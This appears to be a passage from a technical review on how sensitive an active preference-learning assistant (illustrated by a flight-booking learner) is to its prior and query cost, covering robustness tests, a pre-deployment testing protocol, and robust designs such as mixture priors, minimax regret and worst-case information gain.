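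Power-scaling can miss some kinds of sensitivity to the prior. It leaves a uniform prior unchanged, so a robot that starts from a uniform distribution over the unit ball, or a learner that starts at p = 0.5, will always appear insensitive to its prior. It also can't shift a prior without changing its shape, or add values that the prior excludes. If a few samples receive most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable, although the software by Kallioinen and colleagues detects this.

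### Bounds over a class of priors

Derivatives and power-scaling test particular changes to the original prior. Robust Bayesian analysis, associated with the statistician James Berger, instead finds the lowest and highest values of an output over a chosen class of acceptable priors. If the two values are close, the choice of prior within that class has little effect on that output.

If p can take any value from 0.7 to 0.9, the booking learner's belief in "time" after the answer "money" lies between 0.21 and 0.50. The cheap ticket is at least as good throughout that range, so the booking after this answer is robust to the prior. The one-step value of asking, however, ranges from 0 to 2, so at a cost of 0.5 the decision to ask depends on which of these priors the learner has.

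With many weights, searching a class can be hard. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, set out a shortcut for the class of all priors q whose KL divergence from the original prior p is at most ε. For any quantity Z(w), the highest average over the class is

max E_q[Z] = min over λ > 0 of { λε + λ ln E_p[exp(Z/λ)] }

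and the lowest comes from the same formula applied to −Z, with the sign reversed. The search over infinitely many priors becomes a search over one number, λ, using samples from p.

If Z is v(a, w), the formula bounds what the learner would earn if the true prior were within ε nats of the assumed one. With ε = 0.01, the earnings of a booking learner that assumes 0.8 could fall from 9.00 to 8.92, and those of one that assumes 0.95 could fall from 9.50 to 9.16. Choosing ε is hard because few designers know how many nats wrong their prior might be. Around p = 0.8, a radius of 0.01 covers true shares from about 0.74 to 0.85, a much narrower range than the sampling error from 100 customers.

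### Why reweighting a finished run is not enough

Reweighting a finished run can hide the effect of the prior, because the prior also affects whether the learner asks a question. Suppose a booking learner starts with a belief of p = 0.84 that the user cares about time, asks, hears "time" and ends at 0.979. Reweighting this run to a prior of 0.86 gives 0.982, which is almost the same. But a learner that really started at 0.86 would have asked nothing and stayed at 0.86. It would have booked correctly for none of the users who care about money, while the learner that started at 0.84 would have done so for 89 per cent of them.

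A person with a prior of 0.86 should hold a belief of 0.982 after hearing "time", but a learner with that prior might not have heard that answer, because a different prior can lead to a different question. When its two priors were swapped, for example, the learner asked about seats, and reweighting the ticket run can't supply an answer about seats. The derivative has the same limitation because it holds the answers fixed.

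Reweighting works if the questions are fixed in advance and do not depend on the prior. *Optimal experimental design* distinguishes such batch designs from sequential ones, which adapt to earlier outcomes. An active learner is sequential by definition, so the designer has to simulate the whole interview again for each assumed prior. The designer can still reweight users to vary the true prior.

Designers can't rerun an interview with a real person who has already answered, but they can use a recording of it for a partial test. They replay the session under the new prior and check at each step whether the learner would have chosen the same question. The recorded answers are usable up to the first step where the choice differs. Continuing past that step requires simulated answers or new participants.

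### The break-even cost

For the query cost, the most useful figure is the break-even cost, above which the learner stops asking. If all questions cost the same, the break-even cost under the one-step rule is the value of information of the best question. In the booking example, this is c* = 9 − 10·max(p, 1−p) for p between 0.1 and 0.9. If p is above 0.5, raising it by 0.01 lowers c* by 0.1. At p = 0.8, c* is 1, so a learner with a query cost of 0.5 would still ask if the cost nearly doubled, or if p rose by just under 0.05.

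A break-even cost is easiest to judge in the user's own units. In the earlier conversion to time, a 10-second question cost 0.017. At p = 0.8, the decision would change only if the designer had underestimated this cost by a factor of about 60. At p = 0.89, where c* is 0.1, a factor of 6 would be enough.

The break-even cost also depends on how far ahead the learner looks. At p = 0.9, it is zero for a learner that looks one step ahead, but 0.61 per question under the earlier plan of asking again after a surprising answer. At p = 0.8, planning ahead raises it from 1 to 1.22. A report that a question is "not worth asking" should therefore state the stopping rule.

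A cost that is the same for every question affects only when a one-step learner stops, so testing it requires no reruns. Suppose the learner asks three questions with values of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.8, then stops because the best remaining question is worth 0.3. Any cost from 0.3 up to 0.8 would have produced the same interview. A higher cost would have ended it earlier, at a point the designer can find in the log. The designer can thus run each simulated interview once at the lowest plausible cost and use its log to work out the results for the higher costs. This method fails if costs differ between questions, because a change in cost can then change how the questions rank. It also fails for a learner that plans more than one question ahead.

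### Is information gain itself stable?

Testing would be hopeless if tiny errors in the model could change the scores of queries arbitrarily. For errors in the response model, there is a proof that they can't, under mild conditions. Duong, Helin and Rojo-Garcia (2022), in *Stability estimates for the expected utility in Bayesian optimal experimental design*, keep the prior fixed and compare the information gain U under one response model with the gain Ũ under another. If D is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, averaged over the prior, then

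|U − Ũ| ≤ √(K·D) + 2D

where K measures how extreme the log-probability ratios can be. For small errors, the square root dominates, so reducing D a hundredfold tightens the bound about tenfold. They also prove that as the approximate model approaches the true one at every design, its best designs converge on designs that are best under the true model.

Results about the prior are less settled. Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, write that, to their knowledge, no comparable theorem exists for information gain when the prior changes. They propose scoring a query by the Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. They prove that a small change in the prior, also measured by Wasserstein distance, causes only a small change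 in this score. Their proof assumes measurements with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly cover choices between two options.

Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, extend the idea to a family of distances γ and prove that

|U − Ũ| ≤ K̄ · γ(true prior, assumed prior)

for response models that vary smoothly with w. They argue that information gain is fragile because it uses logarithms of probability ratios, which can become arbitrarily large when an outcome is very improbable. Still, in an A/B test where they could calculate both scores exactly, information gain and the Wasserstein score chose the same design, five samples from each group.

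The objection is weaker for queries with two possible answers. If the total variation distance between two priors is δ ≤ 1/2, the predicted probability of an answer differs by at most δ. The first term of information gain, H(answer), then changes by at most H(δ), the entropy of a split between δ and 1 − δ, and the second term, E[H(answer | w)], changes by at most δ bits. Information gain therefore changes by at most H(δ) + δ, which shrinks to zero with δ. This bound is loose, since it allows a change of 0.57 bits when the booking prior moves from 0.8 to 0.9, while the actual change is 0.15 bits.

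Go and Isaac offer a sharper estimate. They show that information gain is concave in the prior, so a straight-line approximation from the original prior p never underestimates the gain under another prior q. The error is at most the KL divergence of q from p. In the booking example, when the prior moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the approximation gives 0.237 bits and the true gain is 0.211 bits. The error is 0.026 bits, about half the bound of 0.053. One can therefore check the opening question under many priors with little computation, although later questions still require simulation.

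A small change in the prior can change which query ranks first even when the scores barely move. Go and Isaac describe two blood tests for a condition. Test A almost never misses it but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients, while test B is wrong for 18.4 per cent of patients, whether or not they have the condition. When the prior probability of the condition is 50 per cent, both tests provide 0.31 bits of information. At 60 per cent, A provides 0.32 bits and B 0.30, and at 40 per cent, A provides 0.28 and B 0.30. Any shift from 50 per cent therefore makes one test preferable, but choosing the wrong one at 40 or 60 per cent loses only about 0.02 bits. A robustness check that records only which query ranks first would exaggerate the problem, so it should also measure this loss.

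### Sensitivity of the final decision

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure how much a decision depends on the belief behind it. They let the posterior shift to the worst alternative within a small divergence ε and ask how much the expected cost rises. For KL divergence and similar measures, the rise is approximately

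√(2ε) · (posterior standard deviation of the expected cost)

up to a constant that depends on the measure and equals 1 for KL divergence. Uncertainty about a weight counts only if it affects the cost of the chosen action, so a preference about seats that the airline assigns would add nothing.

When the booking learner books the fast ticket with belief b, the standard deviation of its payoff is 10√(b(1−b)), which is 5 at b = 0.5, 3 at 0.9 and 1.1 at 0.988. With ε = 0.01, the worst small shift in the posterior would reduce the expected payoff by about 0.71, 0.42 and 0.16 respectively. More answers therefore make the decision less sensitive to the posterior. Gotoh and colleagues show that this sensitivity falls to zero once the posterior concentrates on a single point. Sensitivity to the likelihood, their model of how outcomes depend on the unknown parameters, generally remains.

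A low figure is not reassuring if the learner's confidence comes from misinterpreted answers. The analysis covers a single decision made after the data are collected, so it leaves out how the prior affected the choice of questions.

### A testing protocol

These methods fit together into a procedure that a designer can carry out before deployment.

1. **Set the ranges.** Write down the plausible priors and costs with a reason for each limit, such as sampling error or measured answering times. Include shifted priors as well as wider and narrower ones, and at least one that allows values the original excludes.
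2. **Decide what counts as a problem.** Fix the largest acceptable loss in units the user would recognise, before seeing any results.
3. **Simulate a broad set of users.** Use the same users and the same random errors for every setting, so that chance differences largely cancel. If right bookings are worth 10 and occur 90 per cent of the time, independent runs need about 900 users to bring the standard error of one average down to 0.1.
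4. **Rerun the full interview for every assumed prior.** Log each query, the value of the best remaining query, the number of queries, the final choice and the reward.
5. **Build the cross-table.** Reweight the users for each true prior and find the largest loss. Add priors to the grid wherever neighbouring results jump.
6. **Report the break-even cost** next to the assumed cost, along with the stopping rule.
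7. **Repeat with less reliable users.** Keep the learner's response model fixed while the simulated users make more errors, or errors that repeat. Otherwise the test assumes that the learner reads every answer correctly.
8. **Check real sessions.** Use power-scaling to flag weights that depend heavily on the prior, and replay the recorded answers to find where another prior would have asked something else.

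## Can a learner be designed to depend less on its prior?

If tests show that a result depends on the prior, a designer can look for better evidence about users or change the learner so that the prior matters less. The table lists six such learner designs.

| Design | What the designer supplies | What it protects against | What it gives up if the original model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture prior | Several priors, with a share for each | A wrong prior, if another on the list is about right | Some accuracy, compared with the best single prior |
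| Minimax regret | A set of possible reward weights | Any mistake about which weights in the set are likely | Questions that matter only for unlikely users |
| Possibilistic regret | The same set, and a confidence level for answers | The same mistake, and some wrong answers | More questions than minimax regret |
| Worst-case information gain | A prior and a radius around it | A slightly wrong prior | Sometimes a more informative question |
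| Maximin design | A prior, a response model and a radius | Errors in the prior and response model together | Part of the evidence in each answer |
| Generalised Bayesian design | A prior, a loss function and a learning rate | A wrong response model | Little, according to its developers |

### Mixing several priors

A designer who cannot decide between several priors can use them all. Cuong and colleagues give each prior i a share vᵢ, with the shares adding up to one, and repeat four steps:

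1. Predict each answer to each possible query as Σ vᵢ · Pᵢ(answer), where Pᵢ is the prediction under prior i.
2. Choose a query with any acquisition rule, using these averaged predictions, and ask it.
3. Multiply each share by the probability that its prior gave to the answer, then rescale the shares to add up to one.
4. Update each prior separately with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the booking service doesn't know whether 95 per cent or 50 per cent of its users care about time, and gives each prior a weight of 0.50. The averaged probability of "time" is 0.725, so the one-step learner asks the user at a query cost of 0.5. If the user says "money", the weight of the 95 per cent prior falls from 0.50 to 0.22, because that answer had a probability of only 0.14 under that prior.

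| True share who care about time | Earnings if the learner assumes 95% | Earnings if it assumes 50% | Earnings with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

The mixture loses 0.3 in the first case and avoids a loss of 3.5 in the second. But if the even prior made up less than 22 per cent of the mixture, the averaged probability would stay above 0.85 and the learner would never ask.

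A mixture is itself a prior, so the learner can use any stopping rule with it. It can also be a long way from the truth even when one of its components is exactly right. With four priors that do not overlap, the ℓ1 distance from the mixture to the correct one is 1.5, far beyond the point where the bounds for a single wrong prior stop being useful. Cuong and colleagues therefore proved a separate result, Theorem 5, for a learner that asks until only one hypothesis remains. If the true prior p₀ is one of k equally weighted priors, then

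expected questions ≤ k · α · (fewest possible if users came from the mixture)

expected questions ≤ α · ((k − 1)/m + 1) · (fewest possible if the learner knew p₀)

Here α is again 1 for a perfect planner, and m is the smallest probability of any hypothesis under p₀. The first bound holds because users drawn from p₀ make up a fraction 1/k of the mixture, so their average number of questions is at most k times the mixture's average.

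Both bounds are loose. With four priors, 16 hypotheses that are equally likely under p₀, and a minimum of four questions, the first bound for a perfect planner is 16 questions and the second is 196. But 15 informative questions are always enough to separate 16 hypotheses.

The experiments are more encouraging. Cuong and colleagues mixed the four prior variances from their earlier tests and ran the same 14 classification tasks, using the same 100-point score.

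| Method | Newsgroup tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prior (variance 100), active | 83.37 | 77.05 |
| Mixture, active | 82.71 | 76.59 |
| Worst single prior (variance 0.1), active | 73.48 | 72.72 |
| Mixture, random examples | 78.86 | 74.06 |

The mixture came second on average in both groups, within 0.7 points of the best prior, which nobody could have identified in advance. A learner that used the mixture and chose its examples at random also beat an active learner with the narrowest prior, so a bad prior could hurt performance more than active learning improved it. However, all four priors had the same centre and differed only in width, so the test does not show how well a mixture works when the priors are centred on different assumptions about what users want.

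### Minimax regret

Minimax regret replaces the prior with a set W of weights that the designer considers possible. The regret of an option is how much worse it is for the user than her best option. The learner finds the largest regret that each option x could cause,

MR(x) = max over w in W and options y of [ w·φ(y) − w·φ(x) ]

and recommends the option for which this number is smallest.

For example, suppose a user values an hour of her time at somewhere between $10 and $60. A fast flight costs $30 more than a cheap one and saves an hour. If the learner books the fast flight, she loses at most $20, which happens if she values the hour at $10. If it books the cheap flight, she loses at most $30, which happens if she values the hour at $60. The learner therefore recommends the fast flight, with a maximum regret of $20.

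Before booking, the learner can ask whether she would pay $35, the midpoint of the range, to save an hour. If she says yes, the fast flight is right for every remaining value and the maximum regret is zero. If she says no, the range shrinks to $10–$35, and the cheap flight has a maximum regret of $5. The learner stops once the maximum regret is within a limit set by the designer, so if that limit is $5, one question is enough. The designer can consider the query cost when setting the limit, but the learner never weighs that cost against an expected benefit, because it has no probabilities to calculate one with.

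The method still needs the limits of $10 and $60. If the designer had set them at $10 and $25, the cheap flight would have had zero regret and the learner would have asked no questions. A user who values an hour at $60 would then lose $30 on every trip, just as she would if a prior had given her true value zero probability.

### How many questions does minimax regret need?

In 2003, Wang and Boutilier combined sets of possible utilities with questions about gambles. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extended the approach to problems where the learner must choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. In each query, a person says whether the reward for one action in one situation is above a certain number.

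To choose a query, the learner compares the policy it would recommend now with the rival policy that gives the largest regret. It picks a reward that is still very uncertain and that at least one of the two policies would collect often, then asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range. It doesn't ask about a reward that neither policy would collect, however uncertain that reward is.

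On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, but the learner needed more questions to prove it. At the end, the reward ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. A learner that always asked about the widest range cut the total width to 16 per cent, but its regret fell more slowly.

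In a second problem, the learner divided computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the 900 reward values. These totals are still far above the 10 or 15 questions in most studies with people. The simulated answers were also free of errors.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method designed for about ten comparisons. One motivating case is a Los Angeles agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The set W can be as simple as every weight between −1 and 1. The learner chooses each question as if it were the last, assuming the least helpful answer and then the least favourable weights.

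Vayanos and colleagues tested this on random data with 50 simulated users per dataset. The table compares a version that maximises worst-case utility with the ellipsoidal method, a rival based on Bayesian updating. Guaranteed utility is the recommendation's utility under the worst weights still possible, for the user who fares worst. It is scaled from 0, the guarantee without questions, to 1, the guarantee with full knowledge.

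| Questions | Guaranteed utility, robust method | Guaranteed utility, ellipsoidal method | Average true rank, robust method | Average true rank, ellipsoidal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The robust method gives a much better guarantee, which is what it optimises. The last two columns show the recommended item's place in the user's own ranking, where 1 is the best. For a typical user, the robust method's recommendation ranked higher than the other method's after three and five questions, but slightly lower after ten. Its worst recommendation after ten questions still ranked higher than the other method's worst.

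### When worst-case utility makes questions worthless

Vayanos and colleagues consider both worst-case regret and worst-case utility, and the choice between them can determine whether the learner asks anything. At worst, the fast flight is worth $20 less than the cheap one, so a learner that maximises worst-case utility would book the cheap flight even if an hour could be worth up to $1,000. A learner that minimises worst-case regret also considers what the user loses by missing the fast flight.

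Their Theorem 1 gives a more extreme result, that no question improves the worst-case utility if the learner can blend its options in any proportion. Suppose the booking learner can toss a coin between the two tickets, and the user's weights w can lie anywhere on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). An even toss is worth 5 to every user. A user with weights (5, 5) gets 5 from any booking and might give either answer to "time or money?", so neither answer rules her out. The worst-case utility therefore stays at 5, and the learner has no reason to ask.

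The theorem does not apply to regret. The coin toss has a maximum regret of 5, because a user with weights (10, 0) could have had 10. If the user answers "time" and never errs, booking the fast ticket has a maximum regret of zero. Regret is usually the better criterion for a learner deciding whether a question is worth asking.

### Wrong answers without a prior

Basic minimax regret assumes error-free answers, so one slip can remove the true weights from W for good. Vayanos and colleagues allow for slips with an error budget Γ. An answer may contradict the user's true weights, but only by a limited amount of utility, and these amounts may add up to at most Γ over the interview. If the noise in the user's utilities is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they suggest

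Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where K is the number of questions, p is the probability with which the budget should be large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian error function. For ten questions and p = 0.9, Γ is about 5.7σ. The designer no longer needs a prior over weights, but does need an estimate of the noise.

In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024), the learner takes a large sample of weight vectors and counts how many of the user's answers would have been wrong if each vector were her weights. It keeps the vectors with the fewest mistakes, or within a set margin of the fewest, and looks for an option that is best under all of them.

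If the user errs with probability ρ, a wrong vector that disagrees with the true one on n questions makes on average n(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of 2√(nρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.1 and n = 10, the average is 8 extra mistakes and the standard deviation is 1.9. With n = 3, they are 2.4 and 1.0, so a short interview may need a wider margin.

This method is faster than Bayesian updating, but it is not entirely free of a prior. When every answer has the same chance of being wrong, the vectors with the fewest mistakes are also the most probable under a uniform prior. However, the method does not average over that prior when it makes a recommendation.

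### Possibilistic elicitation

In *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (2021), Adam and Destercke propose a compromise between deleting weight vectors and assigning them probabilities. Every vector starts with a possibility of 1. When an answer with confidence α contradicts a vector, the learner multiplies that vector's possibility by 1 − α. Multiplication is one of three ways they consider for combining answers. With α = 1, the learner eliminates the vector, and the method becomes ordinary minimax regret.

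In the flight example, suppose the user says she would pay $35 for an hour, and the designer sets α at 0.7. Values above $35 keep a possibility of 1, and values below it drop to 0.3. The learner then averages the maximum regret over two nested sets. The set with full possibility, $35–$60, has a weight of 0.7, and the fast flight has no regret there. The whole range, $10–$60, has a weight of 0.3 and a maximum regret of $20. The average is $6, compared with $20 before the question and zero if the learner had treated the answer as certain.

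The next query compares the current recommendation with the alternative that has the highest averaged regret. The learner stops when its averaged regret is low enough, when it reaches a limit on questions, or when the answers contradict one another too much. If the user then said that she would not pay $25 for an hour, no value would fit both answers and the highest remaining possibility would be 0.3. The shortfall from 1, here 0.7, measures the contradiction. Bayesian updating rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 after each answer, so the designer would miss the conflict without a separate check.

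Adam and Destercke prove that, if the answers are consistent, the averaged regret never rises as answers come in and is never below the regret that the ordinary minimax regret method would compute from the same answers. The learner therefore needs more questions than the ordinary method when the user makes no mistakes.

In 200 simulations with 30 options, users answered at random 30 per cent of the time. The learner stopped after 15 questions, or earlier if it detected a contradiction.

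| Confidence α | Average true regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |

Lower confidence more than halved the loss, measured on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and confidence values between 0.5 and 0.7 gave similar results. Contradictions also revealed some users whose preferences did not fit the assumed weighted sum, such as users who put most of the weight on an option's worst feature. Detecting such users took longer when their preferences were close to a weighted sum. The learner can't distinguish between a careless user and a wrong model. Adam and Destercke left the repair of contradictions to later work and did not compare the method with a Bayesian learner.

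### Worst-case information gain

A designer who does not fully trust the prior can make the acquisition rule less sensitive to errors in it. Go and Isaac score a query by its lowest information gain over all priors within a KL divergence of ε from the original. Let D(w) be the KL divergence between the answer probabilities of a user with weights w and the learner's overall prediction. Ordinary information gain is the average of D(w) over the prior, and the robust score is approximately the lowest such average over the nearby priors. The learner computes this lowest average by using D(w) as Z(w) in the formula given earlier for a class of priors. It can reuse the samples it draws for ordinary information gain, so the extra computation is small. The approximation can overstate the true worst-case information gain by at most ε nats.

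In the booking example at p = 0.8, D(w) is 0.12 bits for a user who cares about time and 1.32 bits for one who cares about money. Their average, weighted by the prior, is the ordinary gain of 0.36 bits, and with ε = 0.01 nats the robust score is 0.29 bits. At p = 0.5, D(w) is 0.53 bits for both types, so the robust score equals the ordinary gain. The rule therefore favours queries that are about equally informative for every type of user. In Go and Isaac's example of two blood tests with equal information gain, it picks test B, whose error rate is the same for sick and healthy patients.

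The method does not correct an overconfident prior, because a distribution within a finite KL divergence of the original can't give probability to weights that the original rules out. The robust score is also never higher than the ordinary one, so using it can make premature stopping worse. At a query cost of 0.3 bits, the learner with p = 0.8 would ask under the ordinary rule but not under the robust one. Go and Isaac also define an optimistic score, the highest gain over the nearby priors (0.43 bits here). They use it to correct estimates of information gain that are too low, but it would suit a stopping rule better than the robust score if the designer is mainly worried about stopping too early.

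### Protecting against a wrong response model

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow the prior and the response model to be wrong together. They treat design as a game in which an opponent may change the joint distribution of weights and answers, within a limit on its KL divergence from the designer's model. The learner then chooses the query with the best worst-case information gain. They derive a formula for this gain and show that the matching way to update beliefs is

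p(w | answer) ∝ p(w) · P(answer | w)^α

with α between 0 and 1. A larger limit means a smaller α. At α = 1 the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and as α approaches 0 every query becomes worthless.

With α = 0.5, an answer in the booking example multiplies or divides the odds by three rather than nine. A learner that starts at even odds needs two matching answers to become as confident as it would have been after one. The second answer is unnecessary when the model is right, but worth getting if answers are less reliable than the designer assumed.

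However, weaker answers give the prior more influence. If a learner starts at p = 0.8 and receives the answer "money", ordinary updating lowers the probability of "time" to 0.31, and the learner books the cheap ticket. With α = 0.5, the probability falls only to 0.57, and it books the fast one. A single answer can then change the booking only when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 under ordinary updating. So although the opponent in the game may alter the prior, the resulting update is a poor way to correct a confident prior that is wrong.

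*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) keeps the prior and replaces the response model's likelihood with exp(−ω · loss). The loss measures how badly a set of parameters fits an observation, and the learning rate ω sets how strongly observations count. The method uses the same loss to choose experiments and to update on their results. The main version gives less weight to observations far from an expected value. If the scale of this weighting is one standard deviation, an observation three standard deviations away gets 32 per cent of the full weight.

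In one example, the learner had to find two hidden signal sources while some measurements were corrupted. It found neither with standard Bayesian design but found both with the generalised version. Barlas and colleagues report that their method can match standard design when the model is right and tends to do better when the data contain outliers or the assumed noise is wrong.

These results concern the response model. The method offers no specific protection against a wrong prior and could even make its effects worse. Barlas and colleagues cite a proposal to centre the weighting on the model's predictions. Early in an interview those predictions depend on the prior, so a true answer from an unusual user could look like an outlier. The main loss also requires numerical observations, such as ratings or answering times, because it uses derivatives with respect to the observation. For a choice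 between two options, a designer would need another loss, such as the likelihood raised to a power, which gives the same update as the maximin design.

### Is the size of the set just as arbitrary?

The main objection to worst-case methods is that they replace an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set. Abdulsamad and colleagues accept this for their own method, describing α as a modelling choice much like the prior. Another problem with using a KL radius is that the set is still centred on the original prior.

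Minimax regret has no such centre, but the midpoint of its limits can have the same effect. In the flight example, the fast flight has the smaller maximum regret exactly when the midpoint is above $30. The learner therefore recommends the fast flight with limits of $10 and $60 (midpoint $35), and the cheap flight with limits of $0 and $50 (midpoint $25). A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the same range would make the same choices.

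One reply is that limits are easier to state and check than a full distribution. A user can say whether an hour is worth between $10 and $60 to her, but could hardly judge a probability density or a radius in nats. The guarantee also holds for every user within the limits, whereas one based on a prior holds only on average.

Starting with a wider range also adds few questions in simple cases. If each answer halves the range, narrowing $10–$60 to a width of less than $5 takes four error-free answers, while starting from $5–$120 takes five. The extra question is worth asking to include users whom the narrower range would have permanently excluded. The argument is weaker with many weights, because each one may need its own extra question, and it doesn't apply to α, where more caution discards part of every answer.

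Designers can also base the size on data. Vayanos and colleagues tie Γ to the noise in answers, which a pilot study could measure by asking people the same questions twice. A learner that uses a mixture of priors can correct the shares from the answers it gets. If the booking service assumed the 95 per cent prior, it would not ask any customers. Suppose it instead starts with equal shares on the 95 per cent and 50 per cent priors, asks each new customer once, and carries the updated shares over to the next. If five of the first ten customers say "money", the odds become about 39 to 1 in favour of the 50 per cent prior.
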